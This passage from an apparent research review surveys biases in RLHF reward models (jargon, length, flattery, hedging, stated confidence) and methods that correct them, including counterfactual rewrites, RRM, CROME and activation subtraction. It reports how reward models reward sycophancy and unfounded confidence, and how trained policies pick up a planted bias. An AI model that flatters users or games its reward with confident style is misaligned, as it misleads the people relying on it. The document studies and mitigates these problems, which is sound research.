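To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding rewritten examples to the training data. For jargon, they took Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and the rater had preferred answer A to answer B. GPT-4o rewrote B with jargon, and they labelled A as preferred to this version too. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models on them for three passes. For jargon and lists, they also added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena, in which the feature appears about as often as normal.

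The method needs no new human labels. If answer A was better than answer B, and adding jargon doesn't improve B, then A is still better than the rewritten B. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to prefer the better answer even when the worse one contains jargon. But none of the new pairs compares two equally good answers that differ only in jargon, so nothing in them limits how heavily the model learns to penalize it.

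Suppose that a reward is the sum of a quality score and a bonus w for jargon, and that A's quality score is 1 higher than B's. A's lead over the jargon version of B is then 1 − w, and the loss for the pair is −log σ(1 − w). The slope of this loss with respect to w is σ(w − 1), which is 0.31 when w is 0.2, 0.27 when w is 0, and 0.12 when w is −1. Because the slope shrinks but stays positive, training on this pair will keep lowering w even if the reward model already penalizes jargon.

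Training on ties would push a reward model's weight on an irrelevant feature towards zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in such a feature, with each answer counted as the winner half the time. For a tie, the slope of the loss is ½ tanh(w/2), where w is the weight on the feature. Training pushes w down with a strength of 0.05 when w is 0.2, pushes it up with the same strength when w is −0.2, and leaves it unchanged when w is 0. The paper's proofs concern a simple kind of policy that learns directly from preference pairs, but the loss has the same form for a reward model.

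However, ties are only correct for features that don't affect an answer's quality, such as padding. Vagueness makes an answer worse, so a vague version shouldn't tie with a specific one. Jargon can help a specialist, so a developer who used ties for jargon would have to choose questions on which technical language makes no difference.

Training on the biased losing answers reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. These are the changes for each feature, in percentage points:

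| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the correction did no obvious damage to the reward models' general ability. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. The improvement for vagueness, the larger of the two, depends on the researchers' own votes.

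Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results for flattery and lists to overcorrection. The reward models initially favored flattery less than people did and favored lists equally. Training on the new pairs reduced both preferences, moving them away from the human figures, as one would expect from pairs that push in only one direction.

The jargon result also looks like a general penalty. After the correction, the reward models preferred the jargon version in about 21.7% of pairs, nearly the same as the 20.9% for people. Yet they still disagreed with people on at least a third of the pairs, and unrelated choices made at those two rates would produce 33.5% disagreement. The reward models had learned to choose jargon about as rarely as people do, but apparently not in the same cases, so they did not learn any good reasons the judges may have had for preferring it.

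GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer in each training pair, so signs of its rewriting appear only in losing answers, and the reward model could learn to penalise those signs as well as the jargon. RATE is designed to prevent this confusion, but the correction doesn't use it. The tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions in a test pair are rewrites. The tests also use the same rewriter and much the same instructions as the training pairs, so they can't show whether the correction works on jargon that people write.

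Some of the benefit may come from additional training. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used the same method on three other reward models, adding features such as padding and polished wording to the losing answers. They also trained a copy of each model on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs. On a benchmark of answers that exploit reward models' weaknesses, training on the ordinary pairs alone produced 60% to 71% of the total improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no such comparison, so additional training could also explain part of their improvement.

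The benchmark has a separate category for sycophancy, where the accuracies were as follows:

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Ordinary preference data made all three models worse at resisting sycophancy. The targeted pairs gave better results than ordinary data for every model, but one model still ended up below its starting point. He et al. were not targeting flattery specifically, so this is weak evidence about how well flattery pairs would work. The results do suggest that ordinary human preferences reward flattery to some extent.

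Flattery pairs may also miss the more harmful part of sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Removing that preference presumably takes the same kind of comparison. Adding praise to the losing answer to a recipe request doesn't provide one, because the request contains no false belief to correct. The reward model may learn to penalise "what an insightful question" but still reward an answer that politely confirms a mistake.

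### When the judges share the bias

Miscalibration is measured against the human majority's preference. It can therefore reveal a bias that the reward model amplifies, as it did for jargon, but a bias that the model inherits from people counts as a success. Taking the majority vote of three judges can even strengthen a bias they share. If each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the flattering version, the majority will prefer it 65% of the time, and a reward model that ignored flattery altogether would seem to penalize it too much.

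This makes the flattery result hard to interpret. The corrected reward models preferred flattering answers less often than the human judges did. The researchers believe this is overcorrection, which is right if the judges' preferences were sound. But if flattery swayed the judges, the corrected models were closer to the truth than the judges were. Miscalibration could rise in either case. The questions don't help decide between these explanations because they ask for opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, that can't be checked.

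The low miscalibration for lists has the same weakness. People and reward models both preferred the list in roughly nine pairs out of ten, but the votes don't show whether lists were better for most of these questions or just made the same content look better organised than it was.

There is some direct evidence that human votes reward flattery. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses 49,383 votes, collected up to June 2026, from people who had each talked to two anonymous chatbots. It estimates each feature's effect after allowing for the two models' overall strength. A conversation one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival won about 53% of the time, and the effect was the same after controlling for how well the chatbot had achieved the user's goal. Better-calibrated answers, which hedge where they should, won slightly less than half the time. So did longer answers, which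 suggests that these voters were not biased towards length.

Language models scored the features, and Prolific has a commercial interest in human ratings, so the exact figures may be somewhat off. But if they are roughly right, human votes are a fair standard for judging whether a reward model overrates padding, but a poor one for judging whether it overrates flattery or unfounded confidence. The effect of flattery is only about three percentage points, but training can increase it.

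Replacing the human judges with a language model would not solve this, because the three models in the study strongly favoured flattery. Written instructions may not be enough either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's open model Gemma chose between answers with guidance from a constitution, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The researchers fitted a reward to its choices as a weighted sum of scores on named criteria. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude explicitly discourages it.

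Because the weights were visible, the researchers could override the labels. They fitted another version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. The labels still determined how much each criterion mattered, but a written rule determined whether it could raise or lower the reward. The researchers also found that penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

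A rule like this corrects an inherited bias without unbiased judges, as long as the behaviour can be detected and everyone agrees that it is bad. Almost everyone agrees that flattery is bad, but jargon can suit a specialist and confuse a beginner, so a rule that always rewarded or always penalised it would be wrong for one of them.

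## Correcting biases that nobody named in advance

A developer has to identify jargon as a problem before rewriting answers to contain more of it. Raters may also favour features nobody has thought to test, such as a friendly sign-off or a stock opening phrase. Two methods from Google DeepMind try to remove the influence of such features without a list of them. They show a reward model answers paired with unrelated questions, so that accuracy and relevance can't explain a difference in score. Other researchers use language models to search for the features.

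### Answers to the wrong question

The earlier of the two methods, from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), starts from a weakness in ordinary preference data. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can often predict the rater's choice without using the prompt. If the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs, the model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting words.

RRM, short for robust reward model, mixes in answers to other prompts. Each prompt keeps its own two answers and borrows four more from two other prompts chosen at random. The six answers make 15 pairs. Raters have already labelled one of them, and two rules label the other 14:

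- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins (8 pairs).
- If neither answer belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie (6 pairs).

An answer that raters rejected is still ranked above one borrowed from a different question, on the assumption that a weak answer is better than an irrelevant one. Borrowed answers are as likely to be long as short, so length doesn't predict the winner in these pairs, whereas in the original data the longer answer won about 60% of the time.

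Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the reward model anything, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They kept roughly a third of the tested pairs, which increased the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

They also tested the method on a bias they created by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning answers in the training data. They then added the phrase at random to new answers and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did, although nothing in the method refers to opening phrases.

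### How CROME uses ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further in a method called CROME. CROME prompts a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list the qualities that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Gemini then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. CROME labels the original as preferred if Gemini put errors into a good answer, and the rewrite as preferred if Gemini improved a weak one.

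These pairs teach the reward model which differences matter, but a rewrite can change more than the intended quality. Gemini might make an answer clearer by adding 50 words, and training on the pair would then reward length as well as clarity. CROME therefore uses the pair a second time, with an unrelated question, and labels it a tie. It does the same with the dataset's original pairs.

Suppose that raters have slightly favoured answers ending in "I hope this helps!" and that nobody has noticed. The ties would remove this bias as follows:

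- The reward model has learned to give an extra 0.3 for the sign-off.
- The data contains two answers about boiling an egg, only one of which has the sign-off.
- CROME presents both as answers to "What is the capital of Mongolia?" Neither can earn anything for accuracy or relevance.
- The answer with the sign-off still scores 0.3 higher, because the reward model pays for the sign-off whatever the question is.
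- The tie label turns that gap into an error, and training shrinks it towards zero.

Nobody had to identify the sign-off. The same pair would also reduce the reward for any other difference between the two answers, as long as that reward doesn't depend on the question.

For a gap of Δ between the two scores, the loss is:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

CROME gives the tie loss the same weight as the usual ranking loss. (The paper's formula puts a minus sign before the tie loss, which would push the scores apart, but the text makes clear that the aim is to bring them together.) Like RRM, CROME keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

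### Benchmark and best-of-N results

In Liu and colleagues' own tests, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from Chat-Hard, a category of pairs that are difficult to tell apart, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The best-of-N results are more striking. With 8 samples per prompt, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 36.9% for the ordinary reward model's choices and 47.7% for RRM's. With 64 samples, the rates were 40.5% and 62.8%. The ordinary reward model improved little with more samples, as one would expect if it often chose answers for their more appealing style. Its chosen answers averaged about 3,000 characters, compared with 1,770 for RRM's.

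Liu and colleagues also trained policies on pairs that each reward model had labelled. The length-adjusted win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model, 48.3% with ODIN and 52.5% with RRM. RRM does not specifically target length, but it did at least as well as ODIN, which was designed to remove the effect of length. Leaving out the ties lowered RRM's win rate only to 51.7% and made the average answer one character shorter, so most of the benefit must have come from the pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats one borrowed from another prompt.

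Srivastava and colleagues compared CROME with their own version of RRM, using a different dataset. They trained two kinds of reward model from Gemma 2 9B: a pairwise model, which reads both answers together and picks one, and the usual kind, which scores each answer separately. These are the RewardBench accuracies:

| Category | Pairwise, ordinary | Pairwise, RRM | Pairwise, CROME | Separate scores, ordinary | Separate scores, RRM | Separate scores, CROME |
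|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

CROME's lead over RRM comes mainly from safety and, in the pairwise model, reasoning. On Chat-Hard, it was slightly ahead in one comparison and behind in the other. This suggests that CROME leads mainly because Gemini's rewrites make it better at judging quality, not because it is better at ignoring style. Replacing Gemini with the smaller open model Gemma 3 27B reduced the pairwise average to 85.2%, still well above the ordinary reward model's average.

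The ties seem to matter more in CROME than in RRM. Every version of CROME with some kind of tie did better than a version with only the quality rewrites on both RewardBench and reWordBench, which changes the surface of questions and answers without changing their meaning. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best version kept the original question and had a language model rewrite the losing answer with the winner's content but in its original style.

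Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of N answers from Gemma to each of 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With 4 samples, CROME's choice beat RRM's 28% of the time and lost 14% of the time. With 32 samples, it won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties. The researchers cite the consistent gains as evidence that CROME handles rare features well, since these tend to appear only when there are many samples. But the margin grew because ties became less common. Excluding ties, CROME won about two-thirds of comparisons at every N, so there is no sign that RRM's choices went wrong more often in larger samples. CROME's results against the ordinary reward model were almost identical, which suggests that RRM improved little on the ordinary model in this test.

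### Why confident errors may escape

An unrelated question can only expose a feature that earns reward whatever the question is. A reward model might instead check first whether an answer is relevant and then pay for confidence only if it is:

reward = relevance × (quality + 0.2 × confidence)

With an unrelated question, relevance is zero, so both answers score zero, which already matches the tie label. Training on the tie changes nothing, and the reward model still adds 0.2 for confidence in every relevant answer. The same could happen with length. In practice, networks don't seem to separate unrelated questions from related ones so neatly, since RRM's mismatched pairs did lead to shorter answers to real questions.

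Even if the correction carries over, it can only remove a fixed bonus for confidence, but the right reward for confidence depends on whether the answer is correct. Pairing answers with unrelated questions can't teach the reward model this distinction, because an answer about eggs is neither a right nor a wrong answer to a question about the capital of Mongolia.

In CROME's quality rewrites, Gemini may add an error to a confident answer and keep the tone, which teaches the reward model to prefer the accurate version. But because both versions are confident, any bonus for confidence raises both scores equally, and training doesn't reduce it. To learn that confidence makes an error worse, the reward model needs pairs of wrong answers that differ in tone, with the hedged one labelled as better. CROME could produce these pairs if Gemini listed appropriate confidence among the qualities of a good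 answer, but only for errors that Gemini recognises.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, provide some indirect evidence that the rewrites help. CROME's best-of-N choices were correct more often than those of the ordinary reward model or RRM. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the other reward models scored wrong reasoning too highly when it was detailed and well presented. But CROME would also have done better if it had simply improved at maths, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

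The evidence on relevance alone is less encouraging. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct a question's internal representation from an answer to it. A large error means that the answer reveals little about the question. They used this error as an extra signal in training a reward model. On its own, the signal favoured an original answer over a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it favoured the better answer over the worse one in a benchmark only 48.7% of the time, and 47% on maths, so it could detect padding and flattery but not mistakes. Lu and colleagues warn that their method may reward answers that are on topic but false.

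Lu and colleagues also show how correcting unnamed features can discard useful ones. Their own version of RRM, trained on Gemma 2 9B, had a safety accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 89.7% for an ordinary reward model. On the 2B model, the figures were 68.9% and 83.2%. This contradicts the original paper, in which RRM improved safety, and the table above includes one improvement and one decline. Lu and colleagues had to change how RRM handles ties, and they were testing a rival method, so their version may have been weaker than the original.

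A plausible reason for the drop is that a polite refusal reads much the same whatever the user asked, so it looks like the kind of feature RRM is meant to remove. Yet refusing is often the right response to a harmful request. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with their own method. It tends to treat refusals as off topic, so they switch off its signal for the most extreme cases.

RRM also failed a direct test on a bias that was not named in advance. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a bias and tested three kinds of reward model designed to be robust: RRM; InfoRM, which is meant to discard information that isn't needed to predict raters' choices; and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. All three gave higher scores to answers with the bias, and using them to choose from more samples made the bias more common. Policies trained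 with WARM ended up showing it in almost every answer. Policies trained with InfoRM and RRM showed it in at most 59% and 67% of answers, respectively, but improved much less in quality.

Liu and colleagues had proved that ordinary training can't always distinguish raters' preference for a feature from their preference for the quality that comes with it. RRM's added pairs should separate the two, but in this test they did so only partly. The test is artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the same problem arises in normal training. Their comparison did not include CROME, whose rewrites change quality within a single answer and so might separate a bias from quality more effectively.

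### Searching for the features automatically

A developer can also use a language model to find and name a bias, then correct it with rewritten answers. RewardExplainer, from He and colleagues, is a small language model that explains why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation names a behaviour that may have led to the higher score, such as repeating details from the user's question.

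To check an explanation, a second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the reward model raises the first score and lowers the second. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best version's explanations passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half still failed after training, so the test is still needed to filter them.

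Passing the test doesn't make a behaviour a bias. One question was "Why can cattle fly?" An answer that opened with general facts about cattle scored 0.30, and adding a plain statement at the start that they can't fly raised the score to 3.03. That is a sensible preference. To find biases, the researchers used GPT-5.5 to help pick out behaviours that seemed unrelated to an answer's substance. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral, they arrived at six:

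- **Padding** repeats the same point at greater length.
- **Polished wording** makes the same content sound more expert.
- **Mirroring** restates the user's own details to seem thorough or sympathetic.
- **Broadening** adds related topics that the user didn't ask about.
- **Assertive wording** makes advice sound firmer, as when "you can expect" becomes "you should expect".
- **Quantified uncertainty** adds precise figures that make an answer seem carefully calibrated.

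Assertive wording and quantified uncertainty can each make a claim more believable without adding any evidence for it. Both are about confidence, but they would be hard to capture with a single confidence score, because assertive wording makes an answer sound more certain while an uncertainty figure makes it sound more cautious.

He and colleagues illustrate the behaviours with a question about a model whose accuracy should be around 70%, give or take 2 points. The biased answer includes the phrase "roughly 80–90% confidence", which has no basis in the question. But an answer that reported the 2-point margin would also contain a figure for uncertainty, and would be better than one that omitted it. Their correction adds such figures to losing answers, so it could also teach a reward model to penalise justified margins of error.

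The targeted pairs raised RM-Mistral's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7% on the benchmark of answers that exploit reward models' weaknesses. For FsfairX and RM-Mistral, their advantage over ordinary pairs was larger on JudgeBiasBench, a separate test of bias:

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary pairs | After targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
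| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

The reward models FsfairX and RM-Mistral improved substantially, while Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, barely improved. Each model's accuracy on a test of general judgement changed by less than two points.

Known weaknesses partly shaped the search. He and colleagues trained the explainer partly on the counterfactual pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and on another dataset of known weaknesses, to help it cover more of them. Padding and polished wording are closely related to length and jargon, which those pairs were built to test. The search also depends on GPT-5.5 to separate style from substance. If a feature also makes answers more convincing to GPT-5.5, the model may classify it as substance, which would keep it off the list.

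*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) relies less on a language model's judgement. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. A pattern might check whether an answer has more than five list items. UNMASK runs the code on every example and keeps a pattern only if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in another.

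Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK for text classifiers, but they also ran it on RewardBench 2, a newer collection of preference data, without specifying any biases to look for. They found that length and formatting were associated with losing answers in the subset on staying focused, and that headers predicted the label in the subset on factual accuracy. Length was somewhat predictive even in a subset designed to have neutral labels.

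Like automated analyses of annotators' own choices, this search examines labelled data rather than a reward model, so it can't show whether a model trained on the data will use a given pattern. In Ravuru and Srivastava's main experiments, one combination of words raised the odds of a label tenfold, yet neither of the two classifiers they trained relied on it. A pattern can also reflect real quality. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time, probably because refusing was the right response to those requests.

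Writing each pattern as code makes the search easy to repeat but limits what it can find. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can't detect biases of topic, style or meaning that code doesn't capture. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. That subset may have no bias to find, or it may have one that UNMASK can't express.

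## Subtracting a bias from a reward model's internal activations

If a known bias corresponds to a particular pattern in the activations that reach a reward model's last layer, a developer can subtract that pattern instead of retraining the model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tried this in *One Bias After Another* for length, hedging, stated confidence and agreement with the user. They used the same method and the same five reward models for every bias, so their results test fairly directly whether a correction that works on length also works on subtler features.

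### From two averages to a corrected score

To correct for hedging, the researchers write each answer in two versions, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They then take these steps:

1. They run both versions through the reward model and record those numbers, called activations.
2. They average the activations of the hedged versions and, separately, those of the direct versions.
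3. They subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction, p.
4. Before the reward model scores a new answer, they remove the part of its activations, h, that lies along p.

In symbols:

p = (average with the feature − average without it) / length of that difference

corrected h = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the activations extend along the direction. The strength, α, is 1 for full removal.

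Suppose that the activations consist of two numbers and that the score is their sum. Verbose answers average (7, 8) and concise ones (4, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). The correction then has this effect on two answers:

| Answer | Activations | p · h | Score before | Corrected activations | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | (3.2, −2.4) | 0.8 |
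| Wrong and verbose | (5, 5) | 7 | 10 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 |

The wrong answer had a lead of 5 points, and now the correct one leads by 0.6.

When the last layer is a weighted sum, as it usually is, the correction subtracts a fixed amount for every unit along p (1.4 points in this example). It resembles a length penalty, but it measures the feature from the network's activations, so the developer doesn't need a token count or a tone classifier. The method doesn't use raters' votes either, so it could also remove an inherited bias.

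### Newer models penalise padding

For the length test, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve school maths problems from GSM8K and kept one correct and one wrong solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words. The model then expanded the correct solutions to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often in either version. These are the rates at which it did:

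| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It favored the padded solutions because they were long, and once the correction removed that preference, it performed at chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A padded correct solution may deserve a somewhat lower score than a concise one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer.

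A fixed penalty on length would make the newer models worse. Subtracting a direction from the activations works whether the reward model gives length a bonus or a penalty, because it removes the model's reliance on length. It closed most of the gap for three of the newer models but only about a quarter for Skywork Llama 8B.

The direction came entirely from maths solutions, but subtracting it also lowered DeBERTa's rank correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of requests, from 0.611 to 0.067. For the newer models the correlation rose slightly, as with the AllenAI model, where it went from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues see this as undoing the overcorrection. But these models already tended to score longer answers higher across RewardBench 2, so the correction may have strengthened a preference for length on prompts where they had no length penalty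 to undo.

The correction did little damage to the reward model's general ability. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after removing the length bias and 70.1% after removing the hedging bias. Removing several biases together also gave 69.3%. The paper's statistical test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The small measured differences are therefore more reassuring than the test.

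### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Best-of-N is closer to how developers use reward models. For this test, Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 AlpacaEval prompts. Each reward model then chose from 64 answers to each of 512 other prompts. Subtracting the length direction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

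Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the typical score for an answer's length, did worse here. It cut the average correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within each prompt was 0.12, slightly stronger than with no correction. ODIN's scores had a similar mismatch between the whole dataset and individual prompts.

The benefits for answer quality were small. After adjusting for length, the corrected models' choices beat the originals' 51% to 54% of the time for four models, but only 46% of the time for the AllenAI model. In a separate test on GSM8K, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. DeBERTa accounts for all of that gain. The other four models had almost no length bias within each question, so there was little to correct.

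The researchers did not train any policies against the corrected models, so these results don't show what a policy would learn from the corrected scores.

### Fixing neurons at their usual values

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) describe CIRM, a method that intervenes throughout the network. They count five surface features in 500 examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activations follow the count most closely. They then hold those neurons at their median values whenever the reward model scores an answer, so the neurons' activations are the same for a heavily formatted answer as for a plain one.

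RM-Bench tests this kind of correction well because it separates cases where the better answer is also the more stylish one (Easy) from cases where it is the plainer one (Hard). Shinoda and colleagues tested two reward models, GRM and FsfairX:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| GRM | Huang and colleagues' calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% |
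| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX | Huang and colleagues' calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% |

The calibration made FsfairX better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests it reversed the bias. CIRM avoids this overcorrection, but mainly because it changes little. When FsfairX labelled new training data, it preferred the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs without CIRM and 63.4% with it. Policies trained on CIRM's labels still had higher length-adjusted win rates in all four combinations of reward model and policy, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, but reduced length bias can't explain the improvement for FsfairX.

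Most of the neurons that CIRM selected were in the network's early layers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable parts, and also found formatting features mainly in early layers. Suppressing these features raised accuracy on the Hard cases by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Formatting may be comparatively easy to isolate because a network can detect bold text without understanding the answer. There is less reason to expect features for agreement with the user to be in early layers.

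### What remains after removing the penalty for hedging

Hedging is the more relevant test for persuasion. Fein and colleagues used four sets of questions with known answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, with losses ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B. After the correction, hedging lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.8 points, and two models did slightly better when the correct answer was hedged.

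The method almost guarantees an improvement of this kind. The difference between the average hedged answer and the average direct one is itself a multiple of p, so removing p makes the average gap in score zero on the data used to build the direction. It is more informative to ask when the corrected models still prefer a direct answer. These are averages over the five models and four datasets:

| Comparison | Before | After |
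|---|---|---|
| Direct version of the correct answer preferred, on questions the reward model gets right | 92% | 65% |
| Direct version of the correct answer preferred, on questions the reward model gets wrong | 81% | 40% |
| Hedged version of a wrong answer preferred | 17% | 60% |

The original models favoured directness almost regardless of whether they could answer the question, while the corrected models favoured it mostly when they could. Subtracting a fixed amount for hedging can't create this distinction, so the activations must already have contained it, masked by the general penalty on hedging.

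This is encouraging, because a flat correction seemed unable to make the reward for confidence depend on correctness. But the correction also reduced how often the models preferred a direct correct answer on questions they could judge, from 92% to 65%, when the ideal is 100%. The distinction depends on the reward model's knowledge, so a model that mistakes a false answer for a true one may still prefer the confident version.

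The direction also comes from one stock phrase, although people hedge in many ways. On RewardBench 2, the correction changed the winning answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the old and new winners from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty they expressed, and the average rose from 2.40 to 3.29. The correction affects other kinds of hedging too, though this doesn't show that the new winners were better.

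### Stated confidence needs a different strength for each model

A chatbot can also state its confidence outright. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and noted which label earned the highest score. In a well-calibrated reward model, a high label should win mainly on questions it can answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the winning label and correctness at different strengths of the correction:

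| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

A strength of 0.5 halves the reward model's reliance on the directions for these labels, 1 removes it, and 1.5 reverses it. A strength of 1 doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, because their preferences between labels carried useful information about correctness. A developer needs questions with known answers to choose the strength, and has to choose it again for each reward model.

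Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tried to teach reward models when confidence is appropriate instead of removing its influence. They had found that reward models preferred an answer with a high confidence score attached to the same answer with a low one, even when it was the answer raters had rejected. Their first method, PPO-M, continues training the reward model on four versions of each preference pair, with this loss:

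−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This rewards high confidence on the answer that raters preferred and low confidence on the one they rejected. The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the policy trains:

adjusted reward = r + 2 (r − recent average) (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average is 1. An answer that scores 0 gets a reward of −0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9, and +0.8 if it is 0.1. For an answer that scores 2, a confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8, and a confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.2.

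Leng and colleagues trained policies with both methods and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. For Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the error was 0.173 after ordinary training, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C, while accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. But the policies had mostly become less confident about everything, and were hardly any better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had the higher stated confidence was 58% after ordinary training, 56% with PPO-M and 58% with PPO-C. Other combinations of policy and dataset did show improvement on this measure.

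When the same policy had to answer GSM8K problems without showing its working, it got 10% to 12% right but was still almost certain of its answers, so its calibration error stayed above 0.8 with either method.

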